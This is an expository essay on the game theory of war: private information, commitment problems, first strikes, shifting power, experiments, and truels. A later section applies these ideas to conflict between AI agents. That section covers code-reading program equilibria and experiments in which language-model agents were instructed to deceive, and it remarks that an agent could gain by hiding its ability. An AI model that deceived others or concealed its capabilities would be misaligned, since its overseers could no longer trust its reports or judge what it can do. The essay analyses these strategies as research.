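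Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If Russia put its own chances at 0.9, for example, the two estimates would add up to 1.4, and no division of the prize could satisfy both sides unless their combined costs of war were at least 0.4 of its value. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Russia made no real concessions because its leaders believed Japan was too weak to dare attack. A side that believes it is stronger can therefore provoke an attack by refusing to make concessions.

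A weak side may also fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Giving way would be better if the dispute were the only one, but the reputation may deter further demands. Fearon suggests that Finland may have had this reason to fight the Soviet Union.

Private information doesn't explain every war. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination well before five years have passed. In the 1930s Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims and made concessions. It went to war after becoming more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

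### The advantage of striking first

Two sides may be unable to trust a deal even when they know everything relevant about each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment doesn't deter either one, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out.

Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *p*₂ be A's chance if B strikes first. A will stay at peace only if its share is at least *p*₁ − *a*, and B only if A's share is at most *p*₂ + *b*. If *p*₁ − *p*₂ is greater than *a* + *b*, no share meets both conditions. Suppose two equally strong sides would each lose 0.2 by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins 75 percent of the time. Each side then expects 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 from a surprise attack, so peace would require giving each at least 0.55, which adds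 up to more than the 1 available.

The risk of war depends on the kind of advantage an attacker has. If striking first only reduces the attacker's losses, the bargaining range narrows but doesn't disappear. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes riskier, and states that want above all to survive may become more cautious.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often remove the whole bargaining range. European leaders thought the advantage was large in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range and make other problems harder to solve.

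### When power is shifting

A commitment problem also arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. If they wait until the second, they fight only over the second prize. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

A's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.95 in the second period. If B attacks now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning 2, so its expected payoff is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5.

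To keep the peace, A can give B the whole first prize. But in the second period A could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves at most 0.15 for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to B, which is less than B expects from attacking, so B attacks.

| A's chance of winning, first period | A's chance, second period | B's value from attacking now | Most that A can credibly offer B | Result |
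|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.15 | B attacks |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace can hold |

In the first case, both would be better off if A could commit to giving B all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second. B would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it expects from war, and A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But once A is strong, it will want to break this promise, and B knows it. In the second case, B gets the full 1.3 only if A is generous after becoming stronger. If A takes as much as it can without provoking a war, B gets 0.1 in the second period and 1.1 in total, the same as it expects from attacking.

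The attacker in the first case is the side that is stronger now but losing its advantage. It attacks because of what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, and he emphasises that it need not fear a later attack. In this case, a large capability asymmetry today contributes to the attack mainly because it won't last.

Powell found a similar condition for states that bargain over an endless series of prizes. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prizes' value, peace fails when one side's chance of winning suddenly rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), as long as the states care enough about the future. If war would destroy 10 percent, a sudden rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. A slower rise of the same total size need not cause war, because the rising side can compensate its rival at each step.

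Powell shows that first-strike advantages work in much the same way. A side that talks gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. For patient states, the threshold is again *d*/(1 − *d*), but here it applies to the difference between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance of winning if its rival strikes first.

Some prizes are also sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel and Syria fought over in 1967. Giving up part of such a prize makes it harder to refuse the next demand. Computing power may be such a prize for AI agents. Small concessions don't necessarily lead to war, because each changes the balance of power only slightly. Conceding something decisive, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous.

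Even when power isn't shifting, a side may attack so that it no longer has to spend resources guarding against a rival. Suppose two equally strong sides each get half of a prize worth 1 in every period but spend 0.15 on weapons to deter each other, leaving each with 0.35. If a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of the prize but leave the winner with no rival to guard against, each side expects 0.4 a period from fighting, so both prefer war. Powell describes this as a choice between spending resources to deter a threat forever and accepting the losses of trying to eliminate it. A stronger agent might spend less on defence, which would weaken this motive, but it might also be able to remove the threat with smaller losses.

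### Bargaining in the laboratory

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested how unequal strength affects bargaining between people. Pairs of students in Munich tried to divide 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If they failed, they entered a contest in which each bought "effort", and a player's chance of winning all the points was their share of the total effort bought. One player was stronger because they paid less for each unit of effort. The two players paid 4 and 5 points a unit when the gap was small, and 2 and 7 when it was large. If both chose their effort to maximise expected earnings, the stronger player would win 56 percent of the time with the small gap and 78 percent with the large one.

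Some pairs received a fixed proposal that offered the stronger player 305 points when the gap in strength was small and 427 when it was large. Either player could reject the proposal and start a contest. In other pairs, both players made their demands at the same time, and a contest followed if the demands added up to more than 549. Each of the four versions had 72 participants, who played 30 rounds with changing partners and roles.

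| | Contests when the strength gap was small | Contests when the strength gap was large |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Free demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

The fixed proposals gave both players more than they could expect from a contest, so players who cared only about money should always have accepted them. Yet about a third of pairs fought, and the size of the gap in strength did not significantly affect how often they did. When players could make their own demands, the larger gap roughly doubled the rate of conflict, contrary to the parity prediction.

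An equal split may have helped players with similar strengths coordinate. When the gap was small, 46 percent of pairs peacefully divided the points equally, but fewer than 1 percent did so when it was large. But suggesting a division before players chose their demands only reduced conflict with the large gap from 53.2 to 51.2 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Herbst and colleagues think that players may also have disagreed more about what was fair or how likely they were to win.

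Stronger players had little reason to compromise under free demands. With the large gap, they averaged 311.9 points when they reached a deal and 318.5 when they fought. Weaker players averaged 178.4 points when they reached a deal and 2.7 when they fought. On average, therefore, only weaker players gained from peace, but they also had far more to lose by demanding too much.

With fixed proposals, the weaker player was usually the one who chose to fight. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people dislike ending up behind and will give up money for a chance to finish ahead. They tested this further with proposals that didn't match the players' strengths.

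| Strength gap | Points offered to stronger and weaker player | Stronger player rejected | Weaker player rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 305 and 244 (matches strength) | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| Small | About 275 each | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Small | 427 and 122 | 3.2% | 61.8% |
| Large | 427 and 122 (matches strength) | 8.6% | 32.9% |
| Large | 305 and 244 | 45.4% | 8.1% |

These results support Powell's mismatch condition. When the gap was large, stronger players were about five times as likely to reject a proposal designed for nearly equal players as one that reflected their advantage. When the gap was small, most weaker players fought if offered a proposal designed for very unequal players. But players did not respond only to money. Between nearly equal players, an equal split produced about as much conflict (36.8 percent) as the proposal that slightly favoured the stronger player, because the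 stronger player objected instead of the weaker one.

The experiment changed the expected waste from fighting as well as the gap in strength. The researchers calculated that a contest would waste about 49 percent of the prize when the gap was small but only 35 percent when it was large. In Fearon's terms, the larger gap both moved and narrowed the bargaining range. Some of the extra conflict under free demands may therefore come from this smaller waste.

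Other experiments have produced mixed results. One by Katri Sieberg and others, cited by Herbst and colleagues, found no clear relationship between unequal power and early agreement. Its players made alternating offers, and a lottery decided the outcome if they failed to agree. *Do groups fight more* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) compared one-against-one, two-against-two and two-against-one contests while keeping the expected gain from fighting the same. People chose conflict more often when they entered it in a group. Being in a group may therefore encourage people to fight for reasons that *p* and *c* don't capture, such as having company.

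### Experiments with first strikes and rising rivals

In the contests that Herbst and colleagues studied, both sides could fight back. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a game in which two players earned money over many rounds and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all its earnings, earned much less from then on and could not strike back in later rounds. The attacker gained only protection.

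Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no sign of pure spite but a strong fear of it. A later paper reports that up to 80 percent of players attacked out of fear. Hostility was much lower where players came to trust each other. The experiment suggests that people may attack just because the other side could attack them, even if neither is stronger.

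In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one weapon for a dollar. They could strike in any of these rounds, or in a thirteenth round only for striking, at a cost of 1.50 dollars. A strike by the player with more weapons destroyed only the other player's earnings. If both had the same number, a strike destroyed both players' earnings, and a player with fewer weapons who struck destroyed only their own.

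In one version, one player started with half a weapon. Players could buy only whole weapons, so the two could never be equal. Players struck far more often than in the version where both started with nothing. This is good causal evidence that people attack more when a strike is safe, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts. The advantage in capability was tiny, but it reduced the cost of attacking from the loss of almost everything to 1.50.

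Fear of losing the advantage may also have contributed. If the weaker player bought a weapon and the stronger did not, the weaker would be ahead by half a weapon. The stronger player could prevent this by buying weapons every round or by striking once, so some strikes may have been preventive. Players also could not offer each other money for peace, so the solution that Fearon's argument relies on was unavailable.

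Hiding each player's weapons from the other led to far fewer strikes. Attacking was risky because a player couldn't know who was ahead, although private information can also make bargaining fail. Strikes were also less common when players had to bargain with each other to earn money, since destroying a partner ended the bargaining. Needing a partner raised *s*, the opening section's term for the value of staying at peace.

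Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested what happens when one player is growing stronger. As in the worked example, two players divided a prize in each of two stages, and the odds of winning a war shifted towards the rising player between the stages. The rising player made the offers, and only the declining player could start a war. A war in either stage decided who got both prizes, so a declining player that waited put even its first-stage share at risk. With prizes of 1 and a fighting cost of 0.1, the declining player should attack in the first stage if its chance of winning then is above 55 percent.

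Preventive wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. Both effects were in the direction the theory predicted, but much smaller. Letting players send messages before the game or face the same partner repeatedly also reduced the number of wars. When war caused very large losses, declining players almost never attacked a rising player who offered as much as possible in the first stage. War became more likely when the losses were small. These results suggest that people can sometimes keep the peace without binding promises.

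### Wars between states

Data on real wars cover much higher stakes, but researchers could not assign the states' strengths. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined which characteristics made war more likely among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. After accounting for the other factors, pairs in which neither state was overwhelmingly stronger were more likely to go to war, as the parity prediction implies. But this was only the fifth most important of six conditions. Having a common border came first, followed by the absence of an alliance, the absence of an advanced economy and the absence of democracy. The presence of a major power came last.

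In Bremer's simple comparisons, allied states and economically advanced states tended to fight more. Both relationships reversed once he controlled for the other factors. One reason could be that neighbours have more dealings of every kind, including alliances and wars. The effect of relative strength could also depend on which other factors a study includes.

Statisticians have also pointed out that a pair of states at peace one year will probably be at peace the next, so a century of data on one pair is not a hundred independent observations. In *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, Buhaug (2005) re-examined Bremer's findings with this problem in mind, using updated data.

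William Reed argues in *Information, Power, and War* (2003) that parity is dangerous because states are most uncertain about their relative strength when they are close to equal. This resembles the opening section's argument about mutual optimism. But uncertainty about how much a state is willing to lose may be just as great when one side is far stronger.

Hegre argues that powerful states are more prone to fight, but also found that unequal pairs of states appear less prone to conflict when researchers look at the ratio of their power. If one state in an equal pair doubles its strength, conflict should become less likely because the pair is less equal, but more likely because one state is more powerful. A low rate of conflict among unequal pairs therefore doesn't mean that making one state stronger would reduce the risk.

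The relationship between the balance of power and war may not be linear. Among the studies Powell lists, one by Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was evenly distributed or when one side was dominant, and more likely in between. Powell's model may also explain why the studies disagree. Most compare only the states' strength, but if the danger comes from a mismatch between a state's strength and what it already has, researchers need to measure both.

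National totals can also misrepresent the strength that matters in a particular dispute. *Power, Parity, and Place* describes the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency for a state's power to decline with distance from home. Suppose one state has 100 units of strength and its rival has 60, but the stronger state can use only half of its units, or 50, in a distant dispute near its rival's territory. A study based on totals would record the wrong side as stronger, just as a count of all the males at Ngogo would have.

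Even good measurements may not predict individual wars well. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If states go to war because of something they don't know about each other, researchers will usually find that thing hard to observe too.

War data also leave out most successful threats. In 1938 Germany annexed part of Czechoslovakia without a war because Britain and France agreed to the transfer. This case would not appear in a list of wars, although Germany's strength and readiness to fight largely determined the outcome. If very unequal pairs often settle disputes this way, they will have few wars even when the stronger side is willing to attack.

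## Information and commitment between AI systems

A state can't prove how hard its army will fight, or that it will still honour a treaty in ten years. An AI system might be able to prove both if its rivals could read its code. Private information and commitment problems would then cause fewer fights between AI systems than between states. But code can also reveal a weak point, and a strong agent may be able to read a weak agent's code but not the other way around.

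In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) proposed a research agenda for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on game theory, international relations and machine learning. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked when such research would help prevent conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems that can do most of the work people do. One essay in the series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the conditions under which AGIs would fight.

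### When capable agents would still fight

Clifton calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for all the agents involved. A few implausible cases aside, agents that maximise their expected gains can end up in a costly conflict in only three ways. They may have private information that they can't or won't reveal, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may fail to coordinate, for example because each has already committed to a demand that the other can't accept. Clifton added failure to coordinate to Fearon's list, since Fearon assumed that the sides would find an efficient deal if one existed.

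Some agents may have no reason to bargain. Clifton warns that spite can emerge if developers select agents for how well they do relative to their opponents. Suppose two agents care only about the gap between their payoffs, and a fight would reduce each agent's payoff by 0.2. These losses leave the gap unchanged, so neither agent gains by avoiding them and the bargaining range has no width.

### Programs that read each other

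The previous section described two equally strong sides that could each win 75 percent of the time by striking first and would each lose 0.2 by fighting. If both attack at once, neither has the advantage. The table gives A's payoff first and then B's, assuming they split the prize equally if neither attacks.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.55 |
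| A attacks | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0.3, although peace would have given each 0.5.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Applied to this game, the program is: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, keep the peace; otherwise attack." If both players submit it, each gets 0.5. A player who switches to any other program is attacked and gets at most 0.3. Neither player has a reason to switch, so this is a program equilibrium, and it needs no outside enforcer.

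Tennenholtz's program attacks even a peaceful program if the two differ by a single character. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant one. With a small probability it plays peacefully whatever the other program does. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that move. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 percent, the chain of simulations stops after 20 levels on average, with a peaceful move that every earlier level copies. A program that always attacks would meet a peaceful move from Oesterheld's program 5 percent of the time, but its average payoff would still be only 0.31.

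Unequal strength changes which deals such programs can enforce. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and A would win 90 percent of the fights in which both attack but lose 0.05 by fighting. A fight is then worth 0.85 to A, so A would have no reason to submit a program that keeps the peace in return for half the prize. The two sides could still submit programs that give A at least 0.85 and attack if either side's code differs from the agreed version. Reading each other's code can therefore prevent an attack without reducing what the stronger agent can demand.

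### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this approach to agents with secrets, using an example about war. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would also find out where it is.

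An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. The territory is worth 1, and each country would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 would win 60 percent of the time if strong and 20 percent if weak, so it would accept no less than 0.5 if strong and 0.1 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Country 2 is strong. Offering 0.1 would leave Country 1 with 0.78 on average, while offering 0.5, which Country 2 would accept whether strong or weak, would leave it with 0.5. Country 1 therefore offers 0.1, and Country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

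Inspectors could confirm that Country 2 is strong, but they would also find its weak point. Suppose a sneak attack there would raise Country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lower Country 2's by 0.3, while an attack on the wrong place would lower Country 1's by 0.2. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess where to strike and would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't try a sneak attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. If a strong Country 2 let the inspectors in and then accepted an offer of 0.5, the sneak attack would leave it with 0.2. War is worth 0.5 to it, so it keeps the inspectors out.

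Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, conditional disclosure, each side submits a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device will reveal its own and carry out an agreed deal. In the example, Country 1's device could rule out the sneak attack and give Country 2, if strong, 0.6 of the territory. Country 2 would then get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and Country 1 would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from war. If one side submits a different device, the other keeps its own secrets and punishes the first.

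DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient deals but also bad results, such as both sides attacking in the earlier game. The theorem therefore shows that rational agents could keep the peace, but not that they will. DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that works like Oesterheld's. If its chance of cooperating unconditionally is 1 percent, a player could gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by submitting a different program.

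### Obstacles to mutual inspection

An agent that reads a rival's code needs evidence that this code controls the rival's behaviour, and the rival risks giving away its secrets by sharing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the agents had agreed to reveal, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. Both sides would have to trust the box, which may be difficult if one of them is much better at breaking into software.

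A short rule written by a programmer is easy to check, but most advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters. A commitment may be implicit in those parameters without appearing as a readable rule. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers deliberately coordinated.

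Clifton points out that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Even a system that could build such a successor might fall dangerously behind its rivals while doing so. In some cases, the only way to learn how willing a complex system is to fight may be to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

Differences in capability may make transparency one-sided. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, imagines two civilisations meeting in space, where the more advanced one can study the other's communications and predict its decisions accurately. Suppose A, the stronger agent in the attack game above, can read B's program, but B can't read A's. If B's program doesn't attack, A gets 0.55 by attacking instead of 0.5. B should therefore attack too, and both get 0.3. A would do better if B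 could also read its program, so even a strong agent can have a reason to let a weaker one read its program.

One-sided reading could still prevent some fights. In the previous section's example of private information, A didn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and sometimes made a demand that led to war. If A could read B's true cost, it would demand the most B would accept. This would prevent war but could leave B worse off. If the two are equally strong and A would have been cautious without this information, a B with a cost of 0.3 would get 0.2 instead of 0.4.

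B is in more danger if A reads B's code and finds a flaw that lets it disable B with little effort. B can't verify a promise from A to leave the flaw alone. Conditional disclosure would protect B only if B could check A's device as well as A can check B's.

### Commitments that collide

The ability to make firm commitments can itself lead to a fight. For example, two equally strong agents might be dividing a prize worth 1, with a fight worth 0.2 to each. Each can commit in advance to fight unless it gets 0.7, or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the prize equally, a flexible agent facing a committed one accepts 0.3, and two committed agents fight.

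If *r* is the chance that the other agent commits, committing yields 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r* and staying flexible yields 0.5(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r*. Committing is better when *r* is below two-thirds, so two agents that each estimate *r* at one-half will both commit and then fight. This is more likely when agents lose less by fighting. If a fight were worth 0.29 to each agent instead of 0.2, committing would be better whenever *r* was below about 95 percent.

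Inspection doesn't help if the agents read each other's commitments only after making them. Clifton suggests adding a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining if the first commitments are incompatible. But each agent must include the fallback before it knows what the other will do. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make things worse, because agents whose threats are more credible may make threats more often. Some internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where Clifton worked, supports this concern.

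### Which of Goldstein's premises apply between AI systems

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. The argument concerns AI systems with roughly human-level power, strategic reasoning and goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein sets aside far stronger systems, which would lose almost nothing by fighting us, and compares them to people who step on ant-hills.

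| Goldstein's premise about humans and AI | Does it apply between AI systems? |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities are hard to measure | Yes, though an agent may know more about a copy of itself |
| There are no past wars from which to judge the odds | Yes |
| The two sides analyse evidence differently | Less so for copies or closely related models |
| People may assume that AI will always be docile | No |
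| AI capabilities may grow suddenly | Yes, and on either side |
| The two sides lack shared limits on fighting | Less so, because both may have similar things to protect |

The first two premises show that the odds are hard to estimate, but bargaining fails only if the sides *disagree* about them. Goldstein recognises this and argues that they could disagree because humans and AI may reason from evidence in different ways, people may be overconfident, and each side has a reason to bluff. Two copies of one model, however, might make the same mistake. If both estimate agent A's chance of winning at 60 percent when it is actually 90 percent, they can still agree on a deal. But if both copies tend to overrate themselves, they would disagree about the odds even though they reason in the same way.

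Goldstein's last premise comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that holds back alone gets nothing while the other gets 0.3, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own. Two AI systems would be more alike and might both treat destroying backups as off limits, for example, but they would have no history of respecting that limit.

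### Growth in capability as a reason to attack

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they can increasingly help develop better AI. A side that expects to fall behind may attack before that happens.

Growth matters between AI systems when it is unequal. Suppose two agents have strengths of 60 and 40, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If both become ten times stronger, the odds stay the same. If only the weaker one does, its chance of winning rises from 40 to 87 percent. That 47-point rise is far above Powell's threshold of about 11 percentage points for a war that would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, so the agent that is stronger today has a reason to attack before its rival's upgrade.

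One reply is that the shift may be gradual enough for the sides to keep adjusting their deal, as in Powell's model. Frequent small upgrades might therefore be safer than rare large ones, if both sides can see them. Sudden new abilities are harder to handle because neither side knows when to adjust the deal or by how much.

A rising side may also be content with what it has, especially if it gains from trade with the other. Mohseni cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. The declining side will be deterred from a preventive attack only if it believes the rising side's contentment will last.

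Goldstein suggests capping growth in AI capabilities. Between two AI systems, the rising agent could agree to delay an upgrade or compensate its rival. Clifton describes a stronger commitment, in which the two would jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But allowing an agent even limited self-improvement would shift some power to it, much as conceding strategic territory would.

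Preventive attack also requires an agent that looks ahead. An agent that stops after finishing one task has little reason to fear what a rival will be able to do next month. The argument applies better to agents that have lasting goals, or that act for companies or governments with such goals.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Recent experiments have tested whether language-model agents use commitments and mutual inspection, mostly in games where players can cheat or free-ride on each other but not disable each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points, and the models made over 50,000 decisions.

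Tewolde and colleagues compared the basic games with versions that added a way to support cooperation. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows the models' payoffs on a scale where 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

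| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Partner's record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Partner's record, plus the records of earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, mediators and contracts can both support full cooperation, as can repeated play and a full record if the game is likely enough to continue. In practice, the models did much better with some of these than with others. They used binding commitments well, but the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator would follow its plan and that the payments would go through. Agents outside a laboratory would have to create that guarantee themselves. Contracts also benefited some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 percent, more than full cooperation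 would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested inspection more directly. They gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but even small error rates matter when a misreading leads to an attack. If two peaceful agents each independently mistook the other for an attacker 12 percent of the time, both would hold back in only 77 percent of encounters.

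Agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, they revised their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents gained little over their opponents. Programs that examined the opponent's code during play were most common in the first round. After that, agents mostly adapted their programs between rounds.

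Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the agents' payoffs to simulate which types would spread, and honest agents did not always prevail in the long run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a coin-collecting game, where taking the other player's coin earns one point and deducts two from that player's score, the plain payoff maximisers came to dominate.

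Glass used plain-language strategies instead of code. In each round, one player, the "dictator", read the other's strategy and either split 60 units equally or kept them all. Nine strategies played both roles against each other and themselves, and a language model decided what each would do. A strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, with 59.1 points, and one that always took everything came last, with 40.4. Two other models repeated the judgments and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

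If two strategies each share only when the other would share, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The language model chose sharing, so the result partly reflects that model. The strategies also took turns as dictator, so each could punish those that had taken from it. A permanently stronger agent might always be the dictator, leaving the weaker agent no turn in which to retaliate. With Glass's payoffs, the stronger agent would then earn 4.11 points a round by taking everything and 3.43 by sharing.

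## Coalitions and retaliation against a strong attacker

Even if a weak agent never gets a turn to retaliate, its neighbours may get one. Once a third party is present, an attacker has to consider who will be left after the attack and what they will do next. This can reverse some of the results for two-sided conflicts, and the strongest agent may be the most likely to be attacked.

### The three-person duel

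*Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) sets out an old puzzle about a three-way duel. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 percent of the time and Jones 50 percent. They draw lots once to decide the order, then fire single shots in turn until only one is alive. Each knows how accurate the others are and may aim wherever he likes.

The way to solve it is to start with the two-person duels that might come at the end. Suppose Jones faces Brown and fires first, and let *x* be his chance of winning. He hits half the time. If he misses, Brown must miss too for Jones to get another shot, so

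*x* = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2)*x*,

which gives *x* = 5/9. If Brown fires first, Jones's chance falls to 1/9. Against Smith, Jones wins half the time if he fires first and never if Smith does.

While all three are alive, Smith should shoot at Brown, because Jones is the less dangerous opponent to face afterwards. Brown should shoot at Smith, who will otherwise kill him. Jones should miss on purpose. If he killed Smith, Brown would fire next and Jones would have only a 1/9 chance, and if he killed Brown, Smith would kill him. By waiting, he gets the first shot at whoever survives. The result depends only on whether Smith or Brown fires first, which is equally likely either way.

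| | Smith survives | Brown survives | Jones survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith fires before Brown | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brown fires before Smith | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The worst shot survives most often, but he attacks nobody until one of the others is dead, so the danger to Smith, the best shot, comes from the second-best. The fight between the two best shots resembles the parity prediction, but each attacks because the other would be the most dangerous opponent to face alone, not because he has misjudged his chances.

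The figures change if the players draw lots again before every shot. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, calculate that Smith then wins 29.0 percent of the time, Brown 34.8 percent and Jones 36.2 percent, the reverse of their order of skill. Jones can no longer count on the first shot at the survivor, so he does slightly better by shooting at Smith than by waiting (36.2 percent against 35.6), and both opponents now shoot at Smith. If all three picked their targets at random, Smith would win 43 percent of the time and Jones only 22 percent, so Smith loses his lead because of how the players choose their targets.

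Being too skilled can therefore be a handicap. In Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, the players choose their accuracy one after another before playing this second version. The first player chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1, and the third chooses slightly less than 0.5 and has the best chance of winning, about 5/12. An agent in a similar position would have a reason to hide some of its ability.

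The best shot can still win most games if his advantage is large enough. If Brown and Jones hit only 20 and 10 percent of the time, Smith wins about 70 percent of games in the second version, even though both aim at him. The stronger players can also cooperate. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* analyses a game in which nobody wins anything if all three players hold fire in succession. When the two better shots act before the worst, in one equilibrium they sometimes hold fire, depending on what the others did earlier, and so force the worst shot to act. The best shot then survives most often. The same game also has the familiar equilibrium in which the two best shots aim at each other, so the players' skills alone don't determine who attacks whom.

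With four players, the weakest may become the target. In an example from *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024), two players never miss, a third is less accurate and the fourth is the worst shot. The third player does best by shooting the fourth. If he killed one of the perfect shooters, he would be the second-best of the three left, and the other perfect shooter would kill him. If he kills the fourth, he becomes the weakest of the three left and has a 66 percent chance of winning.

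In these games only the last survivor wins, so players gain nothing from peace and can't make concessions in exchange for safety. They also can't agree on a joint attack. The duels show that being strong can put a player in danger when there is a third party, but real groups have more options than these players do.

### Planned killing of dominant individuals

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers stay fairly equal because they act together against anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement he called a "reverse dominance hierarchy". In his account, it began several hundred thousand years ago, when bullied men started killing violent dominant males in their own groups. A coalition that could kill the strongest man could kill anyone, so selfish people and troublemakers were also in danger and had to restrain themselves to stay safe.

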